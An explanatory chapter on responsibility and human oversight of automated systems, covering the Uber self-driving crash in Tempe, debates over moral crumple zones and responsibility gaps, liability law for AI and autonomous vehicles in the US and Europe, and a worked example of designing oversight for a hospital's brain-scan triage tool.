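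There is a stronger case for keeping the existing investigators and giving them a shared team of AI specialists, with a legal right to obtain logs and test the software. A small general board could investigate accidents that no sector body covers. It would need the power to demand evidence from public agencies as well as companies, since a police force or school district may hold the only record of what its staff saw. It probably could not investigate military strikes, because governments are unlikely to give a civilian board access to classified targeting data.

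## When is it fair to blame the human supervisor?

Safety investigators don't assign blame, but courts and employers have to decide whether the person supervising a machine deserves it. In the best-known case, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

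### What happened in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system approached at about 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
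|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was crossing the road. It also did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for people doing that.

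The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. But the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

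Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had it switch off in self-driving mode. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

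A camera recorded Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down for the last time 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but on both accounts she was not watching the road.

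Street lights lit the crossing and nothing blocked the safety driver's view. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### The company, the state and the driver

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system properly because it rarely fails. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with a person inside.

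About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, who had recorded the system's behaviour and also kept watch. Uber had no safety department, and it rarely reviewed the video from its driver-facing cameras. The few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash.

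The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. In a short letter, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). Meyer (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes probation, the offence can become a misdemeanour. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

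### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's main examples predate self-driving cars. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press at first blamed human error. But the control room had only an indirect reading of the amount of cooling water, and that reading was wrong. Managers had also tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks.

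In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. All 228 people on board died. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

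Elish doesn't think operators always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer got the blame, partly because the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident makes news immediately. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The NTSB first described the software's failures two months later.

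### Does Vasquez fit?

A moral crumple zone requires an operator with limited control, but Vasquez had a good deal of control. Her brakes worked, she had a clear view, and she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. She also knew the rule against phones. Unlike the Air France pilots, who misread a confusing emergency, she missed an ordinary hazard because she wasn't looking.

It is fair to judge the safety driver on the 2 to 4 seconds an attentive driver would have had to respond, not the 0.2 seconds after the alert, because Uber had told her to watch the road throughout. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the vehicle as Level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The lack of time would be a good defence if her job had been to wait for an alert, as in a Level 3 car, but Uber was developing a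 Level 4 system.

Visual Expert, a website on human perception, makes a better objection, that the NTSB contradicted itself by emphasising how badly people supervise automation and then attributing the crash to Vasquez. But the two findings are compatible. Research on attention makes it predictable that some drivers in a large fleet will miss a hazard. It largely excuses a driver who daydreams, but it is a weaker excuse for one whose phone was already streaming a show before the car reached a public road.

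Elish's idea fits the consequences of the crash better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. She deserved some blame, but prosecutors charged nobody else. Nine other drivers had broken the same rule and got extra training. Luck explains much of that difference, since nobody had stepped in front of their cars at the wrong moment. Her neglect also doesn't reduce Uber's blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided.

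### The responsibility gap

Tempe had several candidates for blame. Some philosophers worry about accidents that have none. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that keep learning in use, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could adequately foresee and control what caused it.
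2. Nobody can adequately foresee or control what some autonomous machines do.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because, as Sparrow argues, nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines or face a responsibility gap. Sparrow added that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use these machines as weapons.

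Deborah Johnson (2015) argues that people decide how to design a machine, how much to test it and whether to release it, so lack of control is not simply a fact about the technology. People can be responsible for those decisions even if they could not predict the machine's exact behaviour. The Tempe crash supports this reply. Anyone could have predicted that the software would sometimes misjudge a pedestrian, even though nobody at Uber could have predicted that it would switch between the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle" at that moment.

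Other critics deny that responsibility gaps are new. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare autonomous weapons with engineered products such as bridges, for which society accepts a small risk of failure. If the makers met a reasonable standard and somebody still died, there may be nobody to blame, and this doesn't make bridges immoral. They therefore reject Sparrow's premise that somebody must be to blame for every such death. Blame was also hard to assign before there were learning machines. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to hold any of them to account.

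John Danaher (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but rejects the assumption that they are always bad. Some choices are tragic, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, even if both options were defensible, and letting a machine decide could spare people that burden. The argument is plausible for real dilemmas, but a company could easily abuse it by presenting an avoidable failure as a tragic choice. The Uber crash that killed Herzberg involved no such dilemma, since the car should have braked.

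These replies narrow the gap to harm that nobody could have foreseen, even with careful design and testing. The victim may still deserve compensation, which the law can sometimes provide without finding anyone at fault.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a way to prevent such gaps. They borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on weapons and set two conditions for it.

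**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. One obvious reason is that a car must not hit a person, wherever that person is crossing. Uber's software did not respond to this reason reliably. It delayed braking to avoid dangerous false alarms, which was a legitimate aim, but Uber gave that aim too much weight.

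**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to both understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In Tempe, Vasquez had accepted the job of preventing a crash, but engineers would have understood the braking logic much better. If those engineers assumed that safety was the driver's job, nobody met both parts of the condition.

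On this account, having a person at the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A well-designed car could satisfy both conditions with nobody in it, and Uber's car failed at least one even though it had a driver. The account is harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A passenger who wants a smooth ride and a pedestrian who wants the car to brake early would set the software differently, so someone has to choose between those settings.

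### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) later argued that "the responsibility gap" covers four separate problems.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in a case like Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame or punishment | The driver was alert but had no time, and the makers had taken every reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to those affected | An engineer cannot tell the family why the software misclassified the victim |
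| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their decisions to citizens | A state allows tests without examining whether they are safe |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Each team assumes that another is checking on the drivers |

A conviction addresses only blame for past harm. Punishing Vasquez did not make Arizona examine future tests, and the NTSB noted in 2019 that other companies could still test there just as Uber had. Uber did more about active responsibility, the duty to prevent future harm, when it set up a safety department, brought back the second employee in its test cars and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds.

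### A test of fairness

An employer or court can ask five questions before blaming an overseer. The first four build on Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The fifth matters because people sometimes accept a job that nobody could do well. The table compares Vasquez with the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

| Question | Vasquez | Patriot crew |
|---|---|---|
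| **Knowledge:** Did they know enough about the system and the situation? | Mostly. She knew her duties and had trained for pedestrians crossing anywhere | No. Their training neglected false alarms, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace |
| **Ability:** Could a competent person have done the job? | Watching alone for hours is hard, but putting a phone away is easy | They could hold fire, but had little evidence that the computer was wrong |
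| **Time:** Was there enough time to act? | Probably, with 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver | About a minute, while they believed a missile was coming at them |
| **Authority:** Could they overrule the system? | Yes | Formally, yes |
| **Refusal:** Could they have turned down the role, or its conditions, without a heavy penalty? | Unclear. Uber let staff request a halt to testing over safety concerns only after the crash | Hardly, in combat |

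It is fair to blame people only for what they could reasonably have done differently. Vasquez could have left her phone alone, so it is fair to blame her for using it. It is less fair to blame her for the risks of monitoring the car by herself, because Uber chose that arrangement. The Patriot crew deserve little blame for believing the computer, because they had neither the training nor the evidence to doubt it.

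The same questions apply to the people who design the overseer's job. Uber's managers knew from their own checks that some drivers used phones. They could have kept the second employee or reviewed more video, and they had months rather than seconds to do so. They also had the authority to stop the tests. That may not make them criminals, but they have less of an excuse than Vasquez on every question except refusal, about which little is known.

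## How does the law divide responsibility for harm?

One accident can lead to a prosecution, a claim for compensation, a regulatory penalty and a disciplinary case, and the same person or company can win one case and lose another. An overseer's criminal conviction does not decide who pays the victim. After the Tempe crash, the safety driver received probation, and Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family.

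### Four kinds of proceedings

| Proceeding | What the accuser must prove | How convincingly | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | A forbidden act or omission, and usually a guilty state of mind such as intent, recklessness or serious negligence | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, probation, fine |
| Claim for compensation | Harm, its cause, and usually either negligence or a defective product | More likely than not, in the US and Britain | Money for the victim |
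| Regulatory penalty | Breach of a rule or permit, often without any injury | Varies, but usually less than for a crime | Fine, recall, loss of a permit |
| Professional discipline | Conduct below the profession's standards | Varies by country and profession | Warning, suspension, loss of a licence |

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it was careful. Product liability is often strict, in which case the victim must show that the product was defective but doesn't have to show that an engineer was careless.

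A regulator may need to prove much less. California's utilities commission could fine Cruise for withholding information without deciding whether its car was defective. A medical board could discipline a radiologist who signs AI reports without reading them, even if no patient has been harmed. Safety drivers and remote agents have no comparable professional body, and their usual sanction is dismissal.

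### The Tesla verdict in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its partial automation system, turned on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

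McGee settled with the victims' side, and the case against Tesla went to trial. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. According to CBT News, Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million.

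Tesla's share implies that the jury put the victims' total losses at about $129 million. In Florida each defendant generally pays only for its own percentage of the fault, so Tesla doesn't have to cover the driver's share.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked adequate warnings and three safety features:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads like the one in Key Largo
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
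- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. Under both tests, courts judge a product by what was known when the company made it.

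Tesla blamed McGee alone. According to Carscoops, it argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Business groups supported Tesla's appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the three features were not standard in 2019, that buyers did not expect them, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms.

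The point about false alarms is reasonable, since Ford limited its cars' braking for the same reason. The argument about industry custom is weaker, because General Motors had sold a system with a driver-facing camera since 2017 and restricted it to mapped highways. Also in 2017, the NTSB asked Tesla and other carmakers to let such systems work only where they were designed to.

Causation is harder for the plaintiffs. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and a driver who bends down for a phone can crash in any car. But McGee testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake. If he would have left the phone on the floor in a car without Autopilot, then Autopilot contributed to the crash even though it was not controlling the speed.

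The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the plaintiffs' expert had recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for conduct she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to Electrek.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending.

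The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported. If the court bases that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it uses the victims' full losses of $129 million, the $200 million punitive award is already below the limit.

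### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will let European victims bring a different kind of claim over products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Products already on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules. The directive's original text set the start date a day later, but the EU corrected it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

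The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A maker that still controls a product after sale can also be liable for defects that arise during that time, such as those caused by a faulty update or a missing security fix. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property of any value, and the loss of data they don't use professionally.

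The victim still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but gets more help than before. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so raw logs alone may not be enough.

Courts must also presume some facts unless the company disproves them:

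| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this harm | The causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

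An insulin pump that delivers ten times the programmed dose has obviously malfunctioned. Even a good diagnostic tool misses some bleeds, so missing one faint bleed is not an obvious malfunction, and the patient would probably need the company's test results or the last of these presumptions. A missing log can also help the victim if the law required the product to keep one.

Under the directive, a maker can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a careless overseer. If a defective AI tool and an inattentive radiologist both contributed to an injury, the patient can claim full compensation from the maker, which can then seek a contribution from the hospital. In the Florida case, that rule would have made Tesla liable for all the victims' compensable losses, not 33%. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and European injury awards tend to be much smaller than American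 ones.

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. According to Reed Smith, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted theirs by late summer 2026, twelve other countries had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

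National laws will still differ in some ways after every country has acted. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that Germany, Sweden and several others are keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defence matters for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Under Finland's draft, a victim could win compensation for a defect that no one could have found in testing. Harm from such a defect is one of the cases philosophers call a responsibility gap.

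German industry's main federation objected to including software in the draft product liability law, but it welcomed the government's decision not to add stricter national rules (BDI's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026)).

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Victims could bring such claims against the business or agency that used an AI system, not just its maker. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that the defendant had broken a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

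The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal has no successor (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, argued that the withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty that favoured large technology companies. Opponents of the proposal thought it largely duplicated the new product rules and would burden companies still adapting to the AI Act.

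Existing law fills part of the gap left by the withdrawn directive. Product liability covers people injured by a defective robot, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by biased software must rely on other laws. EU employment law already shifts the burden of proof once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts may be hard to find without seeing the software's scores. Someone wrongly arrested by the police after a face match would have to sue under national law, without the directive's help in proving what caused the mistake.

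### Who answers for a car that drives itself?

Britain, Germany and California have all written rules for automated driving, but they assign the duties differently.

| | Great Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the authorities for the driving | The authorised company | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor, each for their own duties | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
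| Who compensates a victim first | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper, through compulsory insurance | Whoever the victim can show is liable |
| Status | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 | In force since July 2021 | Notices in use since July 2026 |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 departs from ordinary traffic law by making a company, usually the carmaker or software developer, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or suspend the authorisation. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. That immunity ends if the car issues a takeover request and the user doesn't respond within the set period. The user still has other duties, such as having insurance.

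The Act makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay compensation when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Neither the immunity nor this right to payment applies until the government has authorised a car.

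In Germany, a car's keeper, the person or company that runs it at their own expense, must compensate the people it injures regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure. For automated driving, the law raises the limit on this liability for death and injury from €5 million to €10 million per accident. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must maintain it and arrange for a technical supervisor, while the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is safe. The supervisor is liable only for their own mistakes, and the keeper's insurance must also cover that liability.

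Germany's rule for cars with a driver protects drivers less than Britain's does. Drivers who use conditional automation must take over when the car signals them to, and also when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the situation. The law presumes that drivers are at fault for the harm they cause, so they may have to prove that they met this standard.

California's notices of noncompliance address the narrower problem that an officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send these notices to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington. The notice does not itself impose a fine, but the DMV can use it as evidence to restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or speed. Those restrictions may deter a company with thousands of cars more than a traffic fine would, but only if the DMV acts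 on the notices.

Manufacturers must also show the DMV that they can pay damages through insurance, their own funds or a bond. The notice leaves the victim's claim to ordinary negligence and product liability law.

### One cyclist, two countries

Suppose a driverless taxi stops behind a broken-down lorry. A remote worker approves a plan to cross the solid line and pass the lorry. The taxi pulls out and hits an oncoming cyclist, who breaks her leg. Her lost wages, medical costs and pain total 100,000 euros or dollars. It is dusk and her bicycle has no light, so a court decides that she was 20% to blame.

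In Germany, she has to show that the taxi injured her and what she lost. The taxi company is the taxi's legal keeper, so its insurer owes her €80,000. She doesn't need evidence from the taxi's software or the supervisor's screen to win, and the company would owe her something even if nobody there had made a mistake.

The insurer can use the logs afterwards when it tries to recover its money. If the taxi detected the cyclist and still followed the instruction, that suggests the manufacturer is at fault, since German law requires the vehicle to refuse a dangerous instruction. If the sensors missed her but she was clearly visible on the supervisor's screen, the supervisor may also be at fault. The same insurance covers the supervisor, so the insurer would probably bear that part of the cost.

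In California, police could send the manufacturer a notice, but the cyclist would not receive any money from it. She would have to prove that a worker or company was negligent or that the taxi was defective. Her lawyers could demand the logs, the worker's training records and the exact picture on the screen. If she proved her case against the taxi company, she could also receive 80% of her losses, or $80,000. Many companies would settle before trial.

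The difference is largest when everyone was careful and the taxi had no defect, because the German cyclist still gets paid while the Californian could get nothing. Keepers pay higher premiums under Germany's approach, but an injured person doesn't have to reconstruct the software's decision.

### Clinician, hospital or maker?

Medical claims usually begin with the clinician's conduct. A patient whose brain bleed was missed must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented some of the harm. A radiologist who relied on an AI tool's wrong answer may still be liable, while one who ignored its correct answer was not necessarily negligent, especially if the tool raises many false alarms.

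A hospital often has to pay for its employees' negligence. It may also be at fault itself, for example if it used an AI tool on children when the maker had tested it only on adults, ignored reports of errors, or gave radiologists too little time to check the tool's results. The maker may be liable for a defect or an inadequate warning. In the United States, makers usually need to warn the doctor rather than the patient. Federal approval can block some claims over high-risk devices. But most AI tools reach the market because they resemble an existing device, and that route generally gives makers less protection.

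Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed it more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected it and gave standard treatment.

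Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people side with the patient when a radiologist misses something. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI tool had found it, compared with 56% if the radiologist had used no AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too. A lung cancer case showed a similar pattern. In a later experiment by the same group, about three-quarters sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with just over half when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

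These percentages suggest that overruling an AI carries a legal risk that following it may not, but they don't predict verdicts, because real juries hear experts and discuss the evidence. A radiologist worried about this risk could order unnecessary scans for every AI alert. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's result could protect both the radiologist and the patient, if the hospital allows time for it.

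### Who bears the cost in the end?

Compulsory insurance mostly protects people injured on the road, because it gives them someone solvent to claim from. Contracts between companies can't take away a bystander's rights, and the new directive bars makers from excluding or limiting their liability to victims. These protections count against critics' claim that contracts and insurance push liability onto the weakest party.

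The claim is more convincing between businesses. An AI supplier can write a low limit on its liability into a hospital's contract, leaving the hospital to pay the rest of a negligence claim. A large maker may also demand that a small software supplier reimburse it. The directive lets a small supplier rely on a contract in which the maker has waived its right to reimbursement, but a supplier with little bargaining power may not get such a waiver. According to Covington, Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left out this provision, and Germany argued that its contract law already allowed such waivers.

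Insurers can also withdraw cover. Bauer mentions exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026, and uses a mathematical model to explore the effects. A supplier that promises a large payment if its human backup fails has a reason to keep that backup working, but the promise means little if the supplier has neither insurance nor money. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted this incentive as a reason to enforce payments well above the actual loss.

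Individual overseers seldom pay compensation themselves, since employers and their insurers usually do. But critics are largely right that overseers still face personal consequences. They can't pass on a criminal record or the loss of a medical licence, and an employer can dismiss them while its insurer pays the claim.

The victim bears the loss when the company at fault is uninsured and bankrupt. To reduce this risk, California requires driverless car companies to prove that they can pay damages. The AI Act has no such requirement for the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, so a patient harmed by such a system could win in court and still collect nothing.

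## How can an organisation design and test its oversight?

Courts and regulators mostly act after somebody has suffered harm. To prevent that harm, an organisation has to design its oversight before it switches a system on. A sensible order is:

1. List the hazards.
2. Decide which ones a person could detect and prevent in the time available.
3. Give every other hazard a technical safeguard or a limit on use.
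4. Assign authority and arrange a backup.
5. Staff for peak demand.
6. Test the arrangement with real staff.
7. Monitor it in use, with fixed triggers for suspending the system.

A hypothetical hospital scans the heads of 120 emergency patients a day, about 12 of whom have bleeding in the brain. An AI tool marks each scan "suspected bleed" or "clear" and moves the suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologists' list. A radiologist still reads every scan, at about ten an hour.

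### From hazards to safeguards

The obvious hazard is that the tool marks a scan that shows a bleed as "clear" and the radiologist believes it. The radiologist has a reasonable chance of catching the error, because reading the scan is their job and they have several minutes to do it.

The ranking creates a hazard that is easier to overlook. If the tool puts a scan showing a bleed at the bottom of a list of 30, the patient waits about three hours, even if the radiologist then reads it correctly. Nobody can notice the wrong ranking without opening the scan, so this hazard needs a technical safeguard. For example, the software could move any scan that has waited 45 minutes to the top of the list, whatever its score.

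The tool may also stop working without anyone noticing. Gaube and colleagues mention technical faults that keep scans from reaching the AI server. The hospital could automatically send the tool a stored scan with a known bleed every 15 minutes, and return the list to order of arrival if the tool fails to flag it. Gaube and colleagues also warn that such tools do worse on blurred scans and on patients who have had brain surgery. The simplest solution here is a limit on use, so that the tool skips those patients and the radiologist sees "not assessed" instead of "clear".

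Each decision then needs one person responsible for it. When Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system, they found that two official overseers could each leave a problem to the other. In the invented hospital, the radiologist on shift may overrule any result or switch the tool off for the shift without asking. The clinical lead may suspend it for longer, and only the clinical lead may bring it back into use.

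AESIA recommends pairing an immediate off switch with a plan for continuing the work. Air traffic control is a good model because, according to Gaube and colleagues, many organisations keep a basic backup system that does just enough to land every aircraft safely. The hospital's equivalent is a list of patients in order of arrival, on which emergency doctors can mark urgent cases by hand.

Staffing has to match the busiest hours, as Waymo's backlog in San Francisco showed. Suppose 14 scans an hour arrive at a hospital on a Friday evening and staff can read ten, so the backlog grows by four an hour. Seven unread scans take 42 minutes to read, which nearly uses up the 45-minute limit. If a backup radiologist needs 45 minutes to start work, three more scans will accumulate before then, so the hospital has to call for help when four are waiting.

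### Filling in the template

Gaube and colleagues have published a template for documenting such decisions. The organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and their workplace. For each layer of oversight, it then describes the overseers, their tools and their authority, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. It can leave out layers it isn't responsible for.

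One of their worked examples is a head-scan tool. Adapted to the invented hospital, the part on the oversight process might look like this.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Radiologist on shift | Clinical safety officer, with a senior radiologist | Compliance officer |
| Monitor | Compare the tool's mark with the scan and the patient's symptoms | Review missed bleeds, overrides and waiting times every week | Review audits every quarter, and incidents as they happen |
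| Assess risk | Could this mark harm the patient? | Is there a pattern, such as one scanner or patient group? | Is the hospital using the tool as its approval allows? |
| Decide | Accept or overrule | Recommend keeping, restricting or suspending the tool | Require a correction or not |
| Intervene | Correct the report and phone the emergency doctor | Change the settings or the training, or ask the clinical lead to suspend | Order retraining or withdrawal |

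Filling in the template can expose gaps, as it did in the hiring example. But Gaube and colleagues wrote the examples themselves and did not measure whether using the template prevents harm.

### What overseers need from the work

A template can define a job that people find miserable and do badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which 12 psychologists and computer scientists, in groups of three, oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each.

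Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient and impossible to finish, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant found the work more satisfying after deciding to look for students whom the AI might wrongly fail.

The groups wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people doing the same work. They then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it drew them back into grading. Others sorted answers by the AI's confidence or added reminders to take breaks. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow tutors.

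These are the preferences of 12 people, and the workshops did not test whether the new designs helped people find more errors. The paper warns that one of the ideas, giving the AI a human-like character, may increase bias.

In the invented hospital, the radiologists have to read every scan, but the clinical safety officer could make the mistake of redoing the work. An interface that opens with hundreds of individual scans would encourage this, while one that opens with missed bleeds grouped by scanner and type of patient would make the officer's job clearer.

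### Planted threats at airports

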